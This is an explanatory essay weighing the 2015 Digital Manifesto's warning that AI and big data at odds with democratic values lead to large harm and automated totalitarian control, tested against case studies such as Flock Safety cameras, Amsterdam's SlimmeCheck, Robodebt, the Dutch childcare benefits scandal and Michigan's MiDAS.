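# Whether AI that conflicts with a society's values leads to large harm and automated totalitarian control

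## The 2015 warning and the argument it makes

In November 2015 nine European scholars published an appeal about big data and artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that widespread technologies like these will sooner or later cause extensive damage if they are incompatible with a society's core values. They warned that the technologies could lead to an automated society with totalitarian features, and that in the worst case a centralised AI would control what people know, think and do. Core values here are the commitments a democracy treats as basic, namely individual rights, equal treatment, due process, pluralism and self-government. An automated society is one in which machines make or steer most decisions about people, with little human judgement.

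The appeal soon became known as the Digital-Manifest, or Digital Manifesto. Its lead author, Dirk Helbing, is a professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich. Two co-authors were also from ETH: Ernst Hafen, a molecular biologist and former president of the university, and Michael Hagner, who works on the history of cybernetics, the mid-century science of control through feedback. The others were the economist Bruno Frey, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven, the database researcher Roberto Zicari, the international relations scholar Andrej Zwitter and the lawyer Yvonne Hofstetter. Hofstetter ran a company that built and sold AI control systems for supply chains and currency risk, the kind of technology the group was worried about.

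They wrote for the general public. Spektrum der Wissenschaft, the German sister magazine of Scientific American, published the text online and then printed it in its January 2016 issue. Its editor, Carsten Könneker, reprinted it in a book that also included critics, where it appears as Helbing, Frey and colleagues' *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur* (2017) ("digital democracy instead of data dictatorship"). Scientific American published an English version, *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, on 25 February 2017, and Helbing and colleagues reprinted it in 2019. The manifesto's central idea had already appeared in May 2015 in an article in the Swiss law journal Jusletter IT. *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* describes the automation of society as following that of factories and cars, and describes a crossroads between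 top-down control and free participation.

### What the authors saw around them

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed or a list of results. It estimates which items the user will respond to, based on what they and similar users clicked or bought before, and puts those items near the top. A classifier that scores people learns from past records which characteristics went together with some outcome, such as an unpaid loan or a false benefit claim, and gives each new person a number for how closely they resemble those cases. Officials then act on everyone above a chosen score. A large language model is an AI that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, so it can answer questions and hold conversations. Companies build chatbots on it. The nine authors knew recommenders and scoring systems well, but today's chatbots came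 later. Chatbots can argue with a person as well as rearrange what that person sees, an ability the authors could only guess at.

The warning begins with search engines and shopping sites, which had started to tailor suggestions to each user from past searches, purchases, movements and social contacts. The suggestions often fitted so well that people took the resulting decisions for their own. Governments had meanwhile discovered the nudge, a way of presenting options that steers choice without forbidding anything or changing prices much. Helbing counted 90 countries that used it. He and his co-authors used the term "big nudging" for combining nudges with large amounts of personal data to tailor them to each person.

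The 2015 warning presented Singapore as an example of a society run on data. It said that a programme that began as protection against terrorism had come to influence economic and immigration policy, the property market and school curricula. China seemed to be moving in the same direction. The search company Baidu had invited the military to take part in a project to run learning algorithms over its users' search data, and there were reports of a citizen score, a single rating of a person's conduct that would decide their access to loans, jobs and travel visas. Its Western examples included credit checks, shops experimenting with personalised prices, and Karma Police, a British intelligence programme for screening internet use that became public in 2015.

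The evidence for these examples was thinner than the prose suggests. The Scientific American reading list for Singapore and China is mostly journalism, from Foreign Policy, Computerworld and The Economist, and the Economist article was published a year after the German original. The main text describes the citizen score as a plan, known from "recent reports". In a separate box on China, the English version drops this caution and says that all citizens already gain or lose points for everything they do.

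### The argument in five premises

The authors packed their warning into a few sentences near the end and never numbered its steps. Written out separately, with the parts they left implicit, it comes to this:

1. Technologies can conflict with a society's core values.
2. Technologies that do so, once in wide use, cause extensive damage sooner or later.
3. Such technologies could combine into an automated society with totalitarian features.
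4. In the worst case, one centralised AI controls what people know, what they think and what they do.
5. Institutional choices decide which path a society takes.

Premise 1 is implicit in the "if" of the original sentence. Van den Hoven defends it in a separate box, arguing that people build their values into the things they make. His example is Volkswagen, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Premise 5 is the reason for writing a manifesto. The authors thought that society stood at a crossroads, and they ended with ten principles for choosing the better road, from decentralised information systems to digital literacy.

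They were more certain of some outcomes than others. They wrote that damage *will* come, that the automated society *could* come, and that the single controlling AI belongs to "the worst case". The German original shows the same decreasing certainty, but its sentence about the automated society begins with "so", meaning "in this way", which the translators left out. That word makes the automated society one form the damage might take rather than a further stage beyond it.

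The premises therefore need different evidence. If a benefits office relies on a faulty scoring system and wrongly demands money back from thousands of families, the extensive damage supports premise 2. It is very weak evidence of totalitarian rule, because the office may well be in a country with free elections and with courts and newspapers that eventually expose the error. A working surveillance state would support premise 3 but would not show whether one machine could run it. A world in which a single AI directs everyone's knowledge, belief and conduct is by definition also an automated society with totalitarian features, so the outcome in premise 4 can't be more probable than the one in premise 3. Conversely, showing that no central AI could ever govern a country would not show that the benefits office is harmless.

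The wording also makes parts of the argument hard to refute. Because "sooner or later" has no deadline and "extensive" has no threshold, a defender can always say that the harm is still to come. And if the outcome depends on institutional choices, the absence of a catastrophe could mean either that the warning was wrong or that people listened to it. Individual cases are a better test than the general state of the world, because one can often find out what a particular system did, whom it hurt and what stopped it.

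A more awkward problem is that the authors fear the technology's power but also predict that it won't work. They hold that attempts to control opinion are "doomed to fail because of the complexity of the problem", and they think society as a whole is also too complex for anyone to steer from above. Yet they also write that whoever controls the technology can win elections, and that a society steered from above in the name of "liberal paternalism" is "a totalitarian regime with a rosy cover". Perhaps both can be true, since a government might fail to make its people healthier or richer and still succeed in making them obey. But the authors never separate failing to produce good results from failing to stay in control, and premise 4 depends on which of the two complexity causes.

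### Reception

The manifesto quickly found readers outside universities. In *Of digital rights and digital manifestos*, Deutsche Telekom compared it with the 13 digital rights that Heiko Maas, then Germany's justice minister, had proposed in the weekly Die Zeit in December 2015, and judged the scholars' approach broader. The company highlighted their practical demands that citizens receive a copy of the data collected about them, that the law punish unauthorised use of data, and that users be able to choose and configure search and recommendation algorithms.

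Computer scientists were divided over the manifesto. Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht, in FIfF-Kommunikation (2015), the journal of a German association of computing professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, called it valuable and important and asked why his own association had not taken up the subject long before. He also found it heterogeneous, not biting enough, and too loosely argued to reach readers new to these questions. The AI researcher Tarek Besold (2017), in *Wider Vernunft und besseres Wissen?* (roughly, "Against reason and better knowledge?"), charged that the manifesto was alarmist rather than alarming and so harmed its own cause. Weikum (2017), in *Eine Ethik für Nerds*, was milder. He stressed the opportunities of machine learning and suggested considering a public-service internet modeled on public broadcasting.

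Besold's charge fits some passages of the manifesto but not others, if an alarming text frightens its readers in proportion to the evidence and an alarmist one frightens them beyond it. Helbing and colleagues themselves asked whether this was alarmism, right after citing Elon Musk and Bill Gates on the dangers of superintelligence. They conceded that manipulative technologies are only partly effective, and they hedged their closing warning. But the box on China and the flat assertion that algorithms already control people remotely support the charge. At least one sentence is also stronger in English than in German. In German, they feared that the long-term effects of big nudging *could* be fatal, while in English they *expected* that the consequences would be.

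That same November, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), a group of philosophers and others, argued in a discussion paper for a Swiss foundation that very large potential damage deserves serious attention even when its probability is low. By that reasoning, a person could think premise 4 unlikely and still want to guard against it. The manifesto relies much more on claims about what was already happening, so it is more vulnerable to error in those claims. *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz* (Metzinger 2017), an interview with one of the group, appeared in the same book as Besold's critique.

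Helbing kept raising concerns after 2015. In *A new, global fascism, based on mass surveillance is on the rise*, Helbing (2017) reported that he had given business leaders the warning in that title. In *Digital Revolution at a Critical Point*, Helbing (2019) called himself a strong supporter of digital technology but wondered whether society had taken the most promising path with it. Hesse (2020) took the worry further in *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie*, drawing on the sociologist Harald Welzer's idea that democracy can dissolve within its own framework, with no change of regime, while users hand over their data freely and mostly without thinking. If that is right, premise 3 does not require a dictator to start the process. In April 2026, the German academy of engineering, acatech (2026), still cited a 2016 text by Helbing and colleagues,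 most probably the manifesto, alongside the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism and the Contract for the Web.

### The forecasts, eleven years on

Four predictions with dates appear near the start of the manifesto. The five premises don't depend on these predictions, but the predictions are a fair check on the authors' sense of proportion.

The worst of them concerns data. The authors wrote in 2015 that in ten years the world would have 150 billion networked sensors, and that the amount of data would then double every 12 hours. This did not happen, and it could not have. Doubling every 12 hours would multiply the data by about 16,000 in a week and by more than 10<sup>219</sup> in a year. Starting from the roughly 10<sup>24</sup> bits the world produced in 2025, there would be more bits than atoms in the observable universe after about three months. The authors' own chart shows much slower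 growth, with data doubling every 12 months and computing power every 18. Over ten years, data would grow about a thousandfold and computing power about a hundredfold, so the share of the data that machines can process would fall to a tenth of what it was. A gap of this kind is enough to support their point that no centre can keep up with society.

The English and German versions differ on jobs. In the English version, algorithms would *threaten* around half of the jobs of 2015 within 10 to 20 years, which is compatible with almost any outcome. In the German version, they will probably *displace* half of those jobs, a prediction that could turn out false. The period runs to 2035. By late 2026, both Germany and the United States had more people in work than in 2015. Total employment can hide a good deal of displacement, since new jobs replace old ones, but nothing close to half of the 2015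 jobs had gone.

The authors also expected 40% of the top 500 companies to vanish within a decade, by 2025. They did not say which ranking they meant or what counted as vanishing, so nobody can tell whether the prediction came true. Companies drop off such lists because they merge, go private or grow more slowly than others, so a count of missing names would not show how many disappeared because of algorithms.

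Their remaining forecast has held up best. They expected supercomputers to surpass human abilities in almost all areas between 2020 and 2060. This was bold when their main example was a DeepMind program that had taught itself to win 49 Atari games. By late 2026 AI systems outdo most specialists in large parts of mathematics and programming, and the forecast period has more than thirty years left. The authors also said that even a superintelligence could not match the distributed intelligence of a whole population, but they could not test this with a program that played Atari games.

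## What it means for a technology to conflict with a society's values

The manifesto's first premise is that technologies can conflict with a society's core values. This can happen in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

A system conflicts with core values by purpose when its builders made it to do something those values forbid. For example, Sania, Ziosi and Barez report in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) that street cameras in Xinjiang feed a police platform whose software picks out Uyghurs. An ethnicity detector is incompatible with equal treatment however carefully it is used, so the remedy is not to build or buy one.

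A conflict that comes from a technology's design is harder to see. The system's purpose may be respectable, such as catching benefit fraud, but one of its features damages people's rights no matter who runs it. The system might merge databases so that the police can read what citizens told the housing office, or produce a score that nobody can appeal. Engineers can sometimes remove the harmful feature and keep the rest.

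A conflict by use arises when people use an acceptable system for an unacceptable purpose. For example, the authorities in Moscow used Sfera, which lets metro passengers pay with their faces, to find protesters. The remedy is to set rules about who may do what and give someone the power to enforce them.

Real systems often combine these conflicts. Sfera also drew on passport records and other administrative databases, and this design choice made the misuse much easier.

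### Are tools neutral?

Van den Hoven believed that a machine can conflict with a value by design, before anyone misuses it. He warned in Scientific American that the values "embodied" in software would damage society if they were self-serving or discriminatory. His Volkswagen case is a good example. Drivers used their cars normally and inspectors ran their tests properly, yet the cars gave false results every time because of code that neither group could see.

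The American political theorist Langdon Winner made an earlier version of the case in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" He thought a design could settle a dispute within a community, often permanently. His most famous example was the overpasses on Long Island's parkways. According to a biographer, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beach. Winner also thought that some technologies need a particular kind of authority to run at all. An atomic bomb, for instance, needs a strict chain of command.

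The famous bridge story is open to doubt. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the authorities banned buses from such parkways anyway, so a racist motive isn't needed to explain the low bridges. But Winner's argument didn't depend on bad motives. He also described a mechanical tomato harvester from the University of California that only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and Winner did not think anyone had plotted this.

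The opposing view is that tools are neutral. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* explains that, on this view, technologies affect values only once people use them for some purpose, as in the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Explicit philosophical defences are rare, and *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception. Pitt holds that values are what move people to act. He argues that what Moses wanted is a fact about Moses, and that when we look at his roads and bridges we see stone and pavement, not values whose colour or weight anyone could state.

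The view that technology is neutral explains repurposing well. The same camera that helps police find a kidnapped child can, unchanged, help them find a protester. This view also keeps the blame on people, so a police chief can't blame the software. Two of van den Hoven's co-authors, Zwitter and Zicari, wrote that big data, "like any other tool", can serve good and bad purposes, so the manifesto contains both views without trying to reconcile them.

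The neutral view is much worse at explaining why the same people behave differently when they have different tools. In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg points out that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. John Danaher, writing for the technology-ethics institute IEET, adds that the neutral view comforts inventors because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for what their creations do. He also presents the critics' reply that guns make people much more likely to die in a particular way.

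People who hold the embodied view can too easily infer an intention from an effect, as perhaps happened with the bridges. The view is also little help in analyzing a fare system whose designers may have cared only about queues.

Premise 1 can hold whether or not technologies themselves contain values. Even if Pitt is right that values exist only in people, a design still makes some actions easy and others difficult, and one can find out which by examining it. A technology conflicts with core values, in the sense the manifesto's argument requires, if the system as built regularly leads to violations of those values when its likely operators run it.

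### Six systems in six countries

Sania and her co-authors looked for such features in systems already in use. They expected the features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies. They chose six systems:

- Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom
- SlimmeCheck, a welfare-screening algorithm in Amsterdam
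- Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to recommend targets in Gaza
- the Xinjiang police platform in China
- Sfera in Moscow

They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. They used public evidence, most of it gathered in July and August 2025 from press investigations, technical audits, procurement notices, tribunal testimony and leaked screenshots.

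They treated authoritarianism as a set of practices that any government can adopt, rather than a type of regime. They took six characteristics of these practices from the political science literature, then recorded which systems had features that enable each one.

| Mark | Meaning | Systems with enabling features |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive monopolises force and other kinds of compulsion | Flock, UK vans, Lavender, Xinjiang platform, Sfera |
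| Accountability erosion | Formal or informal oversight weakens or disappears | Flock, UK vans, Lavender, Sfera |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist, but nobody meaningfully enforces them | Flock, Lavender |
| Information control | The state monopolises or manipulates information, including through invasive surveillance | Xinjiang platform, Sfera |
| Anticipatory repression | Officials coerce or intimidate people before they act | Xinjiang platform, Sfera |
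| Boundary control | Officials sort people into categories that exclude some from rights | Xinjiang platform, Lavender, SlimmeCheck |

The features are mostly mundane, and none requires especially capable AI. They include widespread merging of data, civil records that police repurpose, gaps in regulation, users who ignore the rules, overreliance on automated decisions, and data that stand in for nationality or ethnicity. British police decide for themselves what counts as a proportionate use of facial recognition vans, because the country has only a patchwork of recommendations on the technology. The Israeli military states that analysts check each target Lavender generates, but according to press investigations, they spent about 20 seconds on each, enough to confirm that the target was male.

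Sania and colleagues conclude that the features don't fall into clear patterns by regime. But in their table, features that enable information control and anticipatory repression appear only in the Chinese and Russian systems, and symbolic safeguards only in the American and Israeli ones. The second pattern makes some sense, since a government that tolerates no oversight has little reason to pretend to have it. Still, six cases are too few to establish either pattern, and the classification involves a good deal of judgement. For example, their definition of information control includes invasive monitoring, yet they don't list Flock under it.

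The study has other limits, which the researchers mostly acknowledge. The six systems differ enormously in scale and purpose, from screening welfare forms to selecting people to kill. The researchers chose systems with enough public information in English, which probably favoured those that journalists had already found troubling. Most importantly, they left safeguards, such as courts or audits that can stop a system, for later work. The study is good evidence for premise 1 because it identifies ordinary design choices that work against due process and equal treatment in democracies. It provides little evidence about how often such choices lead to authoritarian rule, let alone totalitarian rule.

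### Flock Safety

Flock Safety is a private company whose roadside cameras photograph the backs of passing cars and read the plates. Police like them for solving crimes, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). The cameras are now in more than 5,000 American cities and towns, according to an advocacy group's count cited in Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, describes how the company gathers readings from police and private customers on its own servers and lets police search them nationwide, so the police chief of a very small town can look for a car across the country.

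The main safeguard is that officers must give a reason for each license-plate search. In 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained search logs through a public-records request, made in Danville, Illinois, according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety defends local control as ICE reportedly uses ALPR data*. The logs showed local police running searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. The Barbed Wire (2025) counted 109 searches by Houston police that year for which the reason given was "immigration enforcement" in three entries and just "immigration" in the rest. An auditor can't tell from that one word whom the officer was looking for or whether the search was lawful.

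Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) denies any partnership with ICE and says that ICE has no direct access and that customers own and control their data. Even if that is true, ICE doesn't need direct access. It has cooperative agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, as Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) reports. Officers don't always have to run a search, either. The system instantly compares each passing plate with lists of wanted vehicles, and EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) describes one such list, used across the country, that targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. The claim about ownership is also in dispute, since lawyers who reviewed the contracts found that they don't clearly define who owns the data, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meet Flock,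 the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*.

By August 2026 Flock had faced 23 lawsuits in federal court, and more followed. Torpey (2026), in *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him*, reports that one plaintiff alleges sheriff's deputies searched the network for his car for months while he was suing the sheriff. Richards (2026), in *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE*, reports that a class action from December alleges Flock let federal and out-of-state officers search Californian plate data, which state law prohibits. The two allegations illustrate different kinds of conflict. If the Georgia complaint is true, deputies abused a tool, and someone who thinks technology is neutral can blame them rather than the tool. The Californian complaint is mainly about design, since pooling data nationally makes it easy for outsiders to get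 round a state's rules.

Americans disagree about deportations and about Flock's cameras, which raises the question of whose values count. *Why Flock Safety Finds Itself in a Surveillance Backlash* (Rueter, 2026) shows that Flock has many supporters and a growing number of opponents. If "society's values" meant whatever most people want, the system might be compatible with them in some towns but not others.

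But self-government is also a core value, and it concerns who gets to decide. A town can vote for cameras to catch car thieves, and California can decide that federal agents may not search its licence plate data. If any police force can then get the data by asking, neither decision has much effect. Someone who favours deportations also has reason to object, because a later government could use the same data to look for quite different people.

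A satellite navigator also keeps track of where a car is, and hardly anyone regards it as a threat to democracy. The economist Richard Thaler, who helped invent nudging, gave it as a prime example of good nudging, and Helbing contrasted it with big nudging in the manifesto. The user switches the device on and off, sets the destination, and chooses freely among several routes. A driver has no such control over a Flock camera. But the contrast holds only while the driver also controls the navigator's records. If its maker kept a record of every journey and let the police search them, the navigator would be a more precise tracking device than the plate reader.

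### SlimmeCheck

Flock's critics can say the company should have listened to them. Amsterdam is a harder case for premise 1, because its officials shared many of their critics' values and spent years trying to build those values into software.

Amsterdam began designing SlimmeCheck, or "Smart Check", in 2019, partly in response to earlier Dutch scandals over biased fraud detection. Caseworkers screened each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that an algorithm would flag fewer people and be right more often, sparing up to 125 residents from debt collection and saving €2.4 million a year. These figures come from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation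 for which the city shared several versions of the model.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Sania and colleagues list "encoding of protected group characteristics" among SlimmeCheck's features. That description is misleading unless it means indirect traces of those characteristics in the remaining data.

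The city then had to decide what fairness meant. The comparison of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first model, in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, shows how much depends on that decision:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
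| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest bias against foreigners, but the last suggests bias against the Dutch, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

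Better engineering could not have equalised all four. The figures imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data worth investigating, but only 47% of the Dutch, which leaves about 40% and 53% blameless. If the city had achieved its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have had a 35% chance of being flagged (14 divided by 40), and a blameless Dutch applicant a 26% chance (14 divided by 53). Whenever the underlying rates differ, satisfying one definition of fairness means violating another. The rates may also reflect the prejudices of past investigators, whose judgements supplied the labels.

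In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the team reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals, and they did the opposite among applications that didn't need investigating. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and error. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers.

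The city then tried the model on real applications in the summer of 2023, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better than they were at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. Lighthouse Reports suspects the cut-off score was too low, because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. That would explain the extra flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

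In November 2023, after the model had processed nearly 1,600 applications, the city official in charge stopped the pilot. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The decision to stop is therefore weaker evidence against the algorithm than it seems, because both methods treated people unequally and the city had examined the algorithm much more closely.

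### Judging a system before deployment

The Participation Council, a panel of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, had objected from the beginning. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city took some of the panel's advice, including dropping age as a variable, but continued the experiment. Openresearch.amsterdam's project summary, *Slimme Check* (2024), credits the panel with "valuable input", which understates its objection. Members of the elected city council learned of the plan only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

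The panel's objection didn't depend on the bias tests, because even an even-handed algorithm would have subjected every applicant to suspicion in order to catch a few. Whether that is acceptable is a judgement about values, which the city could have debated before anyone wrote code. The people subject to such a system surely deserve more than a consultation, and elected representatives should vote before officials start work on it. A vote wouldn't guarantee agreement, but the decision would at least be an act of self-government.

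A conflict by purpose is usually visible in advance in the specification, and some conflicts by design can also be seen in advance. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have identified the biases in its welfare algorithm before using it, by examining the categories in the model and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Amsterdam did much of what such critics recommend. Its tests caught a real bias in the first model, but they were falsely reassuring about how the corrected model would behave in the pilot.

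Conflicts that arise from how a technology is used are the hardest to foresee, because they depend on people who may not yet be in office. The British scholar David Collingridge observed in 1980 that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to predict, but hard to change by the time those effects are clear. One can still ask what a design would allow a hostile operator to do. Sania and colleagues advise developers to assume that governments may repurpose their systems, and advise policymakers to decide before a pilot begins which results would end the project.

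Amsterdam came close to following this advice. The city promised in the Dutch government's algorithm register to decide after the pilot whether the method was better for citizens, and one official had the authority to end it. Flock's network has no documented pilot of this kind. It grew through separate contracts with thousands of towns, businesses and neighbourhood associations, and a town that cancels its contract removes only its own cameras.

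## How automated systems cause large harm without anyone intending tyranny

Amsterdam stopped SlimmeCheck at the pilot stage. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan took similar ideas much further, and investigators later established in some detail what went wrong. These cases are a good test of premise 2, the claim that technologies in conflict with core values sooner or later cause extensive damage.

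### Robodebt

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who works until December and then loses the job can claim support from January, however much they earned earlier. The tax office's records are less detailed. They show what an employer paid over a period the employer reported, which was often the whole financial year.

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used these records to look for people who had under-reported their income, in a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, explained the method in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Software compared the employer's total with what the person had declared. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person gave no acceptable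 explanation, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights, and the department demanded repayment of any benefit the person would not have qualified for on that averaged income.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost her job, went on benefits and truthfully declared no income for the other 13. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, so she seems to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits.

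The department had compared the same records for years, but it had treated a mismatch as a reason for an officer to read the file, contact the person and question the employer. Officers did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. Under Robodebt the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and the person had to disprove the debt. That could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. Staff left their division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. Some people never saw a letter because they had moved. Others correctly confirmed their annual total without knowing that the department would average it. By late January 2017 the department had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

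According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly one Australian in 60, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe something, but nobody knows how many. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement he approved covers bereaved people who became mentally ill as a result.

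The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. The 2026 settlement provides up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation. SBS puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package whose main item was Robodebt.

Nobody involved seems to have wanted a tyranny. Ministers wanted savings, and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". But the scheme was not an innocent mistake. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had corruptly misled colleagues preparing that proposal,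 and that another had corruptly misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, in 2017. It cleared four others, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The debts were wrong because of a bad calculation, but they kept coming for more than four years because of the officials' behaviour.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must be able to account for it later. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning system that scored each application for its risk of being inaccurate. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being given reasons for the scores.

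One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that applicants without it received higher risk scores. A news article copied in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, instead names dual nationality and low income as the main warning signs. Dual nationality is a different criterion, because a dual national has Dutch citizenship. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority had found that the tax authority unlawfully used nationality in the model and also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted.

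For years the Dutch tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule when it checked childcare benefit claims, so a parent who could not prove payment of a small part of the childcare costs might have to return the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, most of them on low incomes, and that ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

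In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament, which had passed harsh legislation, and the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but he won the election two months later and remained prime minister.

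Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which seems fair. Officials used the model to help decide whom to suspect, but the all-or-nothing rule did not come from it, and some of the worst investigations began when officials suspected a particular childcare agency and investigated all its customers. With the same law and no algorithm, there would still have been a scandal, though perhaps with different victims.

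### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that the system cost $47 million and that the state designed it to run without human intervention. MiDAS could approve and pay a claim, then later reverse the approval. The agency then accused the claimant of misrepresentation and demanded the money back. State law allowed a penalty of four times the disputed sum.

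The errors had several sources. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a fault in importing data, which meant the system often accused people on incomplete information. According to a federal appeals court's 2019 summary of their case, claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, then treated anyone who had reported a week without income as a fraud. The alleged method is very similar to Robodebt's.

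Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years, and that when the state reviewed some of them, 93% proved wrong. The Washington Times (2017) explains that the 93% figure covers only decisions the computer made itself, not all 53,633 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed a smaller share, 47.5%, of the cases it reviewed in early 2017. Even at that rate, nearly half of the accusations were wrong, and at least 20,000 of the people accused were innocent.

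The mistakes also brought in money. The agency's contingent fund, mostly fines from fraud claims, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to another article in the AI Incident Database, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. An agency that profits from false accusations has less reason to look for them. In 2015, Michigan began requiring staff to check fraud findings. Claimants sued that year, and the state agreed in 2022 to settle for $20 million.

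### One error, many cases

Only the Dutch model used machine learning. Robodebt used simple rules, such as dividing a total by the number of fortnights, and MiDAS also applied preset rules, as far as the court records show. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer saying that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. The manifesto was about big data as well as AI, so these cases still count for premise 2. But they suggest that a system can cause extensive damage with very little intelligence, and that the number of people it reaches matters more.

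Replacing many officials with one program can make widespread harm more likely, even if the program is no more likely to be wrong than each official. If 100 officers each handle 1,000 files and each has a 10% chance of misunderstanding the law, on average ten will get it wrong and 10,000 people will suffer. If one program with the same 10% chance of containing the misunderstanding replaces them, the average is still 10,000 victims, but there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of 100,000. The program's mistake is also harder to notice because it is repeated consistently, whereas officers who decide similar cases differently give a clue that somebody is wrong.

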